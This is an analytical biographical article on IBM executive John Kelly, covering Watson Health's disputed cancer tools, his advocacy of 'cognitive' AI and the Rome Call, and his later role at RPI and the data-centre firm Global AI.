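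IBM replied that the tool's recommendations had agreed with experts 90 per cent of the time and that the hospital could have used it, according to MM&M. It also told STAT that Chin's project was separate from Watson for Oncology. Both points have some merit. The auditors examined contracts and spending and expressly gave no opinion on whether the software worked. But the hospital had paid for more than three years of work without getting a system it used to treat patients.

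Kelly answered the criticism in November 2017 in Worth's *IBM's John Kelly on AI, Cognitive Computing & Security*, an interview at a technology conference. He said there had been no "real problems". He argued that in every industry about a third of human decisions are good, a third are middling and a third are bad. He placed doctors who learned nothing from Watson in the best third and said some in the worst third might feel threatened by it. He cited no study for these proportions. The argument is also too convenient, because it lets him dismiss a doctor's complaint without considering whether it is true.

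Kelly's argument about access to specialists was better. The head of India's Manipal Hospitals had told him that the country had only 750 oncologists, too few even for the 300 million people who could afford one. Software that spread specialist knowledge could help there even if the best specialists learned nothing from it.

Most of the research on Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors:

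| Place | What the study or test compared | Agreement | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen | Watson for Oncology with local doctors | About 33% | The hospital |
| Manipal Hospitals, India | Watson for Oncology with a panel of doctors, for breast cancer | 93% | A study published in 2018 |
| Hospitals in other countries | Watson for Oncology with local doctors | Up to 96% for some cancers | STAT |
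| MD Anderson | The hospital's own Watson system with experts | 90% | IBM |
| University of North Carolina | Watson for Genomics with a panel of doctors | 98–99% | Kelly |

The rows are not directly comparable because they cover three products and different kinds of decision. Watson for Genomics, for example, looked for tumour mutations that might point to a treatment. A high rate of agreement also cannot show that a system improves care, because a system that always agreed with doctors would never correct their mistakes. When Watson disagreed with a doctor, researchers would have to follow the patients to find out which was right. By Kelly's account, Watson was supposed to improve two-thirds of decisions, so it would have had to disagree with doctors often.

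At the same conference, the cardiologist Eric Topol asked Kelly why IBM advertised such results before publishing them. Kelly said that 37 papers were under review and that the North Carolina study would appear within 30 to 60 days. It appeared that month in *The Oncologist*. Watson for Genomics had analysed about 1,000 past cases and, in 32 per cent of patients, found potentially useful mutations that the doctors had missed. This is the best result in Kelly's defence, but most of those mutations mattered because they might qualify a patient for a clinical trial, and the study did not show that anyone lived longer.

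### The reports of 2018 and the sale of Watson Health

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice from Watson, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018). DiSanzo replied that the harmful recommendation in the report came from internal testing and did not concern a real patient, and that doctors always made the final decision (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing*).

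The Wall Street Journal followed on 11 August with a report that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or reduced their Watson cancer projects, and that no published research showed that Watson improved patients' outcomes. pbokelly's blog post *IBM Has a Watson Dilemma* (2018) quotes the newspaper as saying that the tools often added little and sometimes gave inaccurate results, partly because there was too little data on rare and recurring cancers.

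Kelly, whom the newspaper had interviewed, published a reply the same day. Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* reproduces most of it. He wrote that 230 hospitals and health organisations used IBM's three cancer tools and that they had reached 84,000 patients, nearly double the number six months earlier. He also cited the North Carolina study and a renewed contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had used Watson for Genomics for nearly 3,000 veterans with advanced cancer.

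These figures are evidence that people were using the tools, but not evidence against the charge about outcomes. They also suggest that the business was small. If hospitals had paid $200 to $1,000 for each of the 84,000 patients, IBM would have earned between $17 million and $84 million in total. In 2016 it had paid $2.6 billion for one health data company, Truven.

Kelly ran Watson Health for two years and was the last IBM executive of his rank to do so, but he did not turn it into a lasting part of the company. In January 2022, a year after he retired, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. IBM did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. It had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions for the unit. The sale included an insurance claims database from Truven and medical imaging software from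 Merge Healthcare, two companies IBM had bought. Francisco Partners renamed the business Merative.

### Kelly's public case for AI

While he was selling Watson, Kelly also argued for his view of what AI should be in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, which IBM published in 2015. He preferred the word "cognitive" to "artificial". Older computers were deterministic, he wrote, while cognitive systems were probabilistic and could offer hypotheses and recommendations. As in *Smart Machines*, he left goals and values to people. He thought the technology might be the only chance of solving problems such as cancer and climate change, and proposed judging it by practical results, including financial returns and lives saved.

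He returned to the subject in a March 2016 article for Time, after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Kelly congratulated its makers but said that games were orderly, whereas real problems had ambiguous rules and sometimes no right answer. Watson's difficulties in hospitals supported his point. He also wrote that he had worked on the team behind the technology for Deep Blue, a more modest claim than the one he made to Union College.

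Kelly said in both texts that the aim was neither self-awareness nor autonomy, and in the article he saw "little value in trying to re-create human capability". IBM later took a similar position in the first of its AI principles, stating that the purpose of AI was to "augment human intelligence". This described what IBM sold reasonably well but was a poor guide to the field. By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling autonomous agents that often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

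Kelly presented the controversy over AI as part of an old dispute between people who believe in progress and people who fear it. He wrote that "the verdict is in" among scientists, and that they broadly agreed the technology was worth pursuing and that they needed to develop it responsibly. That agreement did not settle fears about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. In January 2015 many AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI systems beneficial, and the attached research agenda discussed how people might lose control of them. Kelly argued that cognitive systems would not be autonomous, but this could reassure people only as long as companies chose not to build autonomous ones.

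Kelly predicted in the 2016 article that AI would create valuable new jobs, especially for people skilled with data. The evidence on jobs is still mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. In the 2017 interview Kelly also agreed that almost everyone, from the chief executive down, would eventually use AI at work. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year.

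His most accurate forecast was about computer security. In 2017 he predicted that attackers would use AI programs that learn and change inside a network, and that defenders would need their own AI to stop them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. But it also said that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so Kelly was right about the threat but has so far overestimated how much defenders would need AI.

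Kelly's firmest promise was transparency. He said IBM would tell customers when it was using AI, how and where it had trained the system, and how the system had reached a decision, and that their data would remain theirs. He claimed that a doctor could click through Watson's "entire decision tree". Two months earlier, Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, had told STAT otherwise. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients whose cancer had. Kang could read the study but could not find out why Watson had chosen the drug. A list of references is useful to a doctor, but it explains a recommendation only if the system used those references to produce it.

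### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

Kelly made a similar commitment for IBM at the Vatican on 28 February 2020, when he signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Catholic body that studies medical and bioethical questions, had organised it. The other first signatories were the Academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia; Microsoft's president, Brad Smith; the head of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, Qu Dongyu; and Italy's minister for innovation, Paola Pisano. The document has six principles:

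- Transparency: people must be able to understand AI systems.
- Inclusion: the systems should take everyone's needs into account.
- Responsibility: those who design and use AI must answer for it.
- Impartiality: developers must not create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: systems must work dependably.
- Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

At the ceremony Kelly said that AI could make the world healthier and more prosperous only if human interests and values shaped it from the start. He also announced that IBM would work with Bambino Gesù, the Holy See's children's hospital in Rome, which would use Watson to gather data about brain cancer and other diseases.

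The Call binds no one. It has no inspections, penalties or test of whether a product complies, so a company can sign it and change nothing. Watson for Oncology, as Kang had described it, would have had trouble meeting the first principle. Supporters say the Call was meant to build agreement among companies, governments and religions that had no common standard, and that it advocates new regulation, especially of risky technologies such as facial recognition.

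IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition that June. In his letter to Congress on the decision, Krishna cited racial profiling, mass surveillance and IBM's own principles, but did not mention the Call. The decision is therefore weak evidence that signing the Call changed what the company did.

The Call has gained support mainly outside the technology industry. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and Cisco, a network equipment company, signed in April 2024. Leaders of several Asian religions signed at a meeting in Hiroshima that July, and some universities have also joined. This breadth of support strengthens the supporters' argument about building agreement, but it does little to answer the objection, since most of the new signatories do not make AI systems.

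### Supercomputers, the pandemic and retirement

IBM's hardware had a better record in these years than its medical software. In 2014 the US Department of Energy had ordered two supercomputers from IBM and its partners for $325 million: Summit, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Sierra, for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Summit was the fastest computer in the world from June 2018 until June 2020, and Sierra reached second place in November 2018.

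Kelly called Summit the "fastest and smartest" supercomputer. It could perform about 200 million billion calculations a second at its peak. Each of its 4,608 units combined two IBM processors with six from Nvidia, and Nvidia's chips did more than nine-tenths of the arithmetic. GlobalFoundries made the IBM processors under the agreement that Kelly had helped negotiate. The design suited neural networks, which require huge numbers of simple calculations to be done at once. In 2018 a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nvidia and Oak Ridge used Summit to train a neural network that identified extreme weather in climate data, and won a share of the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

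In late February 2020, around the time of his trip to the Vatican, IBM asked Kelly to set up and lead its COVID-19 task force. The company had about 350,000 employees, most of whom were soon working from home. Meanwhile, researchers at Oak Ridge used Summit to simulate how more than 8,000 compounds might attach to the new coronavirus, and picked 77 for laboratory study. In March, IBM helped the White House and the Department of Energy start a consortium that gave other scientists free time on powerful computers.

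Kelly retired from IBM on 31 December 2020, aged 66. He had made the decision on 15 December, according to IBM's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors that the company signed three days later. CRN reported that he was still in charge of Watson Health at the time. According to the notice, IBM could call him back as a consultant for $7,800 a day, or $3,900 for less than four hours' work.

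## University boards, honours and Global AI, 2010 to 2026

Kelly was a trustee of Union College and RPI long before he left IBM, and in 2023 he became chair of RPI's board. In 2024, at 70, he returned to business by co-founding Global AI, which builds data centres for customers who don't want to share their AI computers.

### Chairing RPI's board

Kelly joined RPI's board in 2010 and led its Academic Affairs and Research Committee from 2013. He also headed the search for a successor to Shirley Ann Jackson, RPI's president since 1999. The board chose Martin Schmidt, an RPI graduate who was then provost (senior academic officer) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Schmidt took office on 1 July 2022.

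Schmidt's background was similar to Kelly's. He is an electrical engineer who directed MIT's Microsystems Technology Laboratories from 1999 to 2006. As provost, he played a central part in creating a college of computing with a $350 million gift. Kelly said in RPI's announcement that he had known Schmidt "for many years".

That December, Schmidt told the university in *New Leadership for Board of Trustees* that the board had elected Kelly chair from 1 January 2023. Curtis Priem, a founder of the chip company Nvidia who left it in 2003, became vice-chair. Kelly was still chair in June 2026, according to Union College's *Technology pioneer John Kelly III ’76 to be featured speaker at Commencement*.

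RPI's best-known computing project under Kelly's chairmanship is a quantum computer. Quantum computers store information in quantum states called qubits, and may one day solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. In June 2023 RPI announced that it would install an IBM Quantum System One. The 127-qubit machine opened in a former chapel in April 2024, and was the first that IBM had placed on a university campus. RPI also became a founding member of Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that share a computing centre in Buffalo.

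Kelly cannot be credited with the quantum computer just because trustees normally approve commitments of this size. Schmidt ran the university, and Priem was the main donor behind the project. IBM, Kelly's former employer, supplied the computer, and its ties to the board grew closer. Darío Gil, then director of IBM Research, became a trustee in January 2024 and joined the two committees on which Kelly had served, according to RPI's *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute Welcomes IBM’s Dr. Darío Gil* (2024). Gil brought expertise in quantum computing but had a conflict of interest whenever the board discussed business with IBM.

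Renew Rensselaer, an alumni group, criticises the way RPI chooses its trustees. It argues that boards whose members always select their own successors "risk becoming isolated, insular, and like-minded", and points out that RPI once had trustees elected by alumni. The group also describes the board's members as major donors. The two trustees who joined in January 2025, the battery entrepreneur Mukesh Chatter and the biotechnology investor Meghan Lenihan Moulder, fit that description, since Schmidt called both "strong financial supporters" in the announcement from RPI (2025). But they are also RPI graduates with experience in technology businesses, so they may not have been chosen mainly for their money.

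Kelly became a trustee of Union College in 2003, chaired the board from 2015 to 2019 and then became a life trustee. He and his wife, Helen-Jo, have paid for a digital arts laboratory and supported a computing laboratory and a centre for the study of the Adirondack mountains. He also arranged for IBM to give the college a computer cluster, according to Union College's *IBM executive elected chair of Board of Trustees*.

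### Awards for chips and for organising research

Kelly has received two honours named after Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel and co-inventor of the integrated circuit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip companies, gave him its Noyce Award in November 2009, and the IEEE gave him its Noyce Medal in 2014. The two honours are easy to confuse because RPI's *John E. Kelly, III, M.S. ’78, Ph.D. ’80, D.H.L. (Hon.)* calls both of them awards.

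| Year | Honour | Given by | Work recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Robert N. Noyce Award | Semiconductor Industry Association | Contributions to the microelectronics industry |
| 2010 | Alumni Hall of Distinction | New York's Commission on Independent Colleges and Universities | Contributions to the state's economy |
| 2010 | Frederik Philips Award | IEEE | Management of research and development |
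| 2011 | Alumni Gold Medal | Union College | Contributions to the college |
| 2013 | Election as a member | National Academy of Engineering | Contributions to engineering, the standard for all members |
| 2013 | Arthur M. Bueche Award | National Academy of Engineering | Advancing US chip technology through collaboration between government, universities and companies |
| 2014 | Robert N. Noyce Medal | IEEE | Contributions to microelectronics, including copper wiring |

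The Philips and Bueche awards are the most informative because they honour Kelly's work in bringing research groups, companies and public money together, for which there is the best independent evidence. The IEEE and the Academy are also more independent judges than Union College, where Kelly was already a trustee when he received its medal, or the Semiconductor Industry Association, which he later chaired. According to Union, the association's chairman praised Kelly in 2009 for helping to train scientists and engineers. RPI has also given him a lifetime achievement award.

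He had three honorary doctorates by the end of 2022, including a Doctor of Science that Union Graduate College had awarded him by 2009. Union College awarded him an honorary doctorate of engineering on 14 June 2026.

### What Global AI sells

Global AI builds and runs "single-tenant" facilities, each reserved for one customer, whereas an ordinary cloud company divides its computers among many. It describes the facilities as "air-gapped", meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. The company supplies the land, power, cooling and computers, and the customer uses them to train AI models or to run models it already has.

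Sami Issa, who founded the company with Kelly and is its chief executive, said in SiliconANGLE's *Inside GlobalAI’s bet on next-generation data centers* (2026) that the reason for this is that once an AI provider has seen a company's secrets, they enter the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and are "near impossible to extract". This can happen if the provider trains on its customers' data, but the leading AI companies offer businesses contracts that rule this out. Physical isolation is therefore most valuable to customers who can't rely on a contract, such as armed forces and intelligence agencies. Isolation also makes it harder for regulators or the public to find out what a customer does with the machines.

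At IBM, Kelly had promised customers that their data would remain theirs, and isolation is a physical way to keep that promise. Global AI's other main term, "sovereign", is more ambitious. The company says its data centres let nations and companies develop AI "within their own jurisdiction", which can be literally true for an American customer.

It is harder to apply to HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and Global AI's best-known partner. Intelligent CIO North America's *Global AI and HUMAIN partner to accelerate sovereign AI* reports that the two will build large data centres in the United States. HUMAIN may control who uses its machines there, which would give it privacy from other companies, but it would not be legally independent of the United States, because the machines will be under American law and American courts could order access to them.

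### Endicott and the plan for a gigawatt

Global AI's first data centre is at 1701 North Street in Endicott, New York, the town known as IBM's birthplace. IBM ended its presence in the town when it gave up its lease on the building in October 2023, according to Data Center Map's *Global AI Endicott*. The directory lists the site's capacity as 32 megawatts. It also credits Kelly with "creating" Watson, an even bigger claim than calling him its "father".

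On 16 March 2026, Global AI (2026) announced that it had finished installing Nvidia GB300 NVL72 systems at Endicott and now had the largest cluster of them in the state. Each system is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 AI chips that work together as one computer. In the same announcement, the company said it was "actively deploying" 7,000 GB300s, so some may not have been running yet. It said the computers would initially have 16 megawatts of power available.

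These figures are consistent with each other. If the 7,000 are individual chips, they would fill about 97 racks, and 16 megawatts would give each rack about 165 kilowatts. Issa told SiliconANGLE that the company was building racks of 150 to 250 kilowatts, while most data centres had racks of 8 to 40 kilowatts.

Issa also said that each rack was an "exaflop" machine, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. That is five times the peak speed of Summit, the supercomputer Kelly had promoted at IBM, but the two figures measure different calculations. Nvidia reaches its speed with 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work, while Summit's figure is for the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations usually need. Summit was far faster than one of these racks at 64-bit calculations.

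The company's targets are 100 megawatts in 2026, 250 in 2027 and 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in 2029. The 2029 target is more than 60 times the initial load at Endicott. The company plans to install Nvidia's next generation of systems, Vera Rubin, across its sites.

### Money and customers

Nvidia took part in one of Global AI's funding rounds. This is some evidence of confidence in the company, but Nvidia also profits when Global AI buys its chips. On 10 August 2026 Global AI announced its first debt financing, $441 million from lenders led by J.P. Morgan. According to Pulse 2.0's *Global AI Secures $441 Million J.P. Morgan-Led Financing*, the company said it had $6.2 billion in contracted revenue, $1 billion of it for infrastructure already built and delivered.

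Contracted revenue is money customers have agreed to pay, often over several years, not money the company has received. Global AI still had to build the facilities for about 84 per cent of that revenue, by its own figures. The loan supports the claim somewhat, since lenders usually examine a borrower's contracts. But the debt is secured, so the lenders need not believe in the whole plan, because they can seize assets if the company fails to pay.

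Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, so $441 million would pay for less than 1 per cent of one. Issa told SiliconANGLE that customers would take a gigawatt "within a week" if he had it to offer. Even if he is right, the company has to find the capital, sites and electricity first.

### The dispute in Colorado

In December 2025, Global AI paid $15.6 million for its next big site, 438 acres in Weld County, Colorado, that were once a Kodak factory complex and later belonged to the imaging company Carestream, according to KUNC's *GlobalAI data-center company buys Carestream property* (2025).

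The company began converting a building there, but county inspectors soon cited it for working without permits, Heltzell (2026) reported on 3 August in *Weld cites GlobalAI for unpermitted work at data-center site*. The county also issued stop-work orders, according to The Rocky Mountain Collegian. Global AI first planned to appeal the citations but then agreed to correct the violations.

On 9 September the county's commissioners approved the data centre by five votes to none after an all-day hearing. Wilson (2026) reported in *Weld County commissioners approve permit for Global AI data center* that most speakers opposed it and that the county had received more than 400 written comments. Residents worried about water, electricity and noise.

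The worry about water was the weakest of these for the first phase. The permit requires a closed cooling system that reuses its water, with a first fill of 65,000 gallons. After that it needs about 6,500 gallons a year, which is what an average American household uses in about three weeks.

Electricity is a more serious problem. At full load, the first phase needs 27.5 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 average American homes use. Global AI told the commissioners that a local electricity cooperative was prepared to supply 35 megawatts, and showed them a letter in which the cooperative agreed to serve the site. A lawyer for Windsor Renewal, which opposed the project, objected that the letter did not allocate the power the project needed, covered only three years and did not include a plan for getting the power to the site.

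The permit does not settle these questions. It covers only the current 41-acre proposal, and any expansion needs another review, according to Direct Message News' *Weld County, Colorado just approved what would be the state's largest AI* (2026). The nearby city of Greeley has set an 18-month deadline for negotiating a final agreement with the company, meant to secure a long-term water supply.

Opposition continued after the vote. By 1 October, a citizens' group was collecting signatures to block the project (Woodruff, 2026, *Weld County group collecting petition signatures to block Global AI data center*). The owner of the neighbouring industrial park sued the commissioners, alleging that they had manipulated county rules and improperly helped the developer (Dunn, 2026, *Landowner alleges Weld County commissioners bent rules for data center project*).

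Global AI then bought out one of its most prominent opponents, the property group Broe. *GlobalAI buys Windsor land for $62M as Broe ends data-center opposition* (Heltzell, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company had paid $62 million for 431 acres near the site. Broe had told the commissioners in September that people would not want to live in the 2,000 homes planned next to a data centre. Global AI paid about $144,000 an acre, four times what it had paid a year earlier for land with buildings on it. The high price suggests that ending Broe's opposition mattered a good deal to the company.

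Global AI will probably miss its target for 2026. In September it had one data centre in operation and three more under contract. Its chief operating officer, Michael Cadigan, said only that the first hall in Colorado could open later in the year. Even with Endicott running at its full 32 megawatts and the whole first phase in Colorado open, the total would be just under 60 megawatts, and the company would need 40 more from other sites.

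Kelly's own contribution to this is hard to judge. As chairman and chief technology officer, he shares responsibility for the plans, but the company's announcements about HUMAIN, the Endicott systems and the loan quote Issa or the head of sales.

### What Kelly has said since leaving IBM

In a 2024 interview with Union College, Kelly said that his physics courses had prepared him to build computers, and that psychology, political science and philosophy had given him the "human perspective to lead and be a responsible technologist". That view is consistent with his argument at the Vatican that human values should shape AI from the start.

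He returned to Union on 14 June 2026 to speak to more than 500 graduates. He described the changes he had worked through, from the slide rule and calculator to Watson and today's AI, and urged the students to find what made them happy and do it. "For me, it's building and fixing things," he said, explaining why he had started a company at 70. Union College's *Commencement shines the spotlight on the Class of 2026* (2026) includes no comment from him on the risks or regulation of AI.

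At IBM, Kelly wrote that cognitive computing did not aim for autonomy. Global AI, however, plans to install Vera Rubin systems, which an Nvidia director promoted in the company's March announcement as a way "to power agentic AI", programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Kelly may still prefer systems that support human decisions, but his company now stands to profit from demand for autonomous ones.
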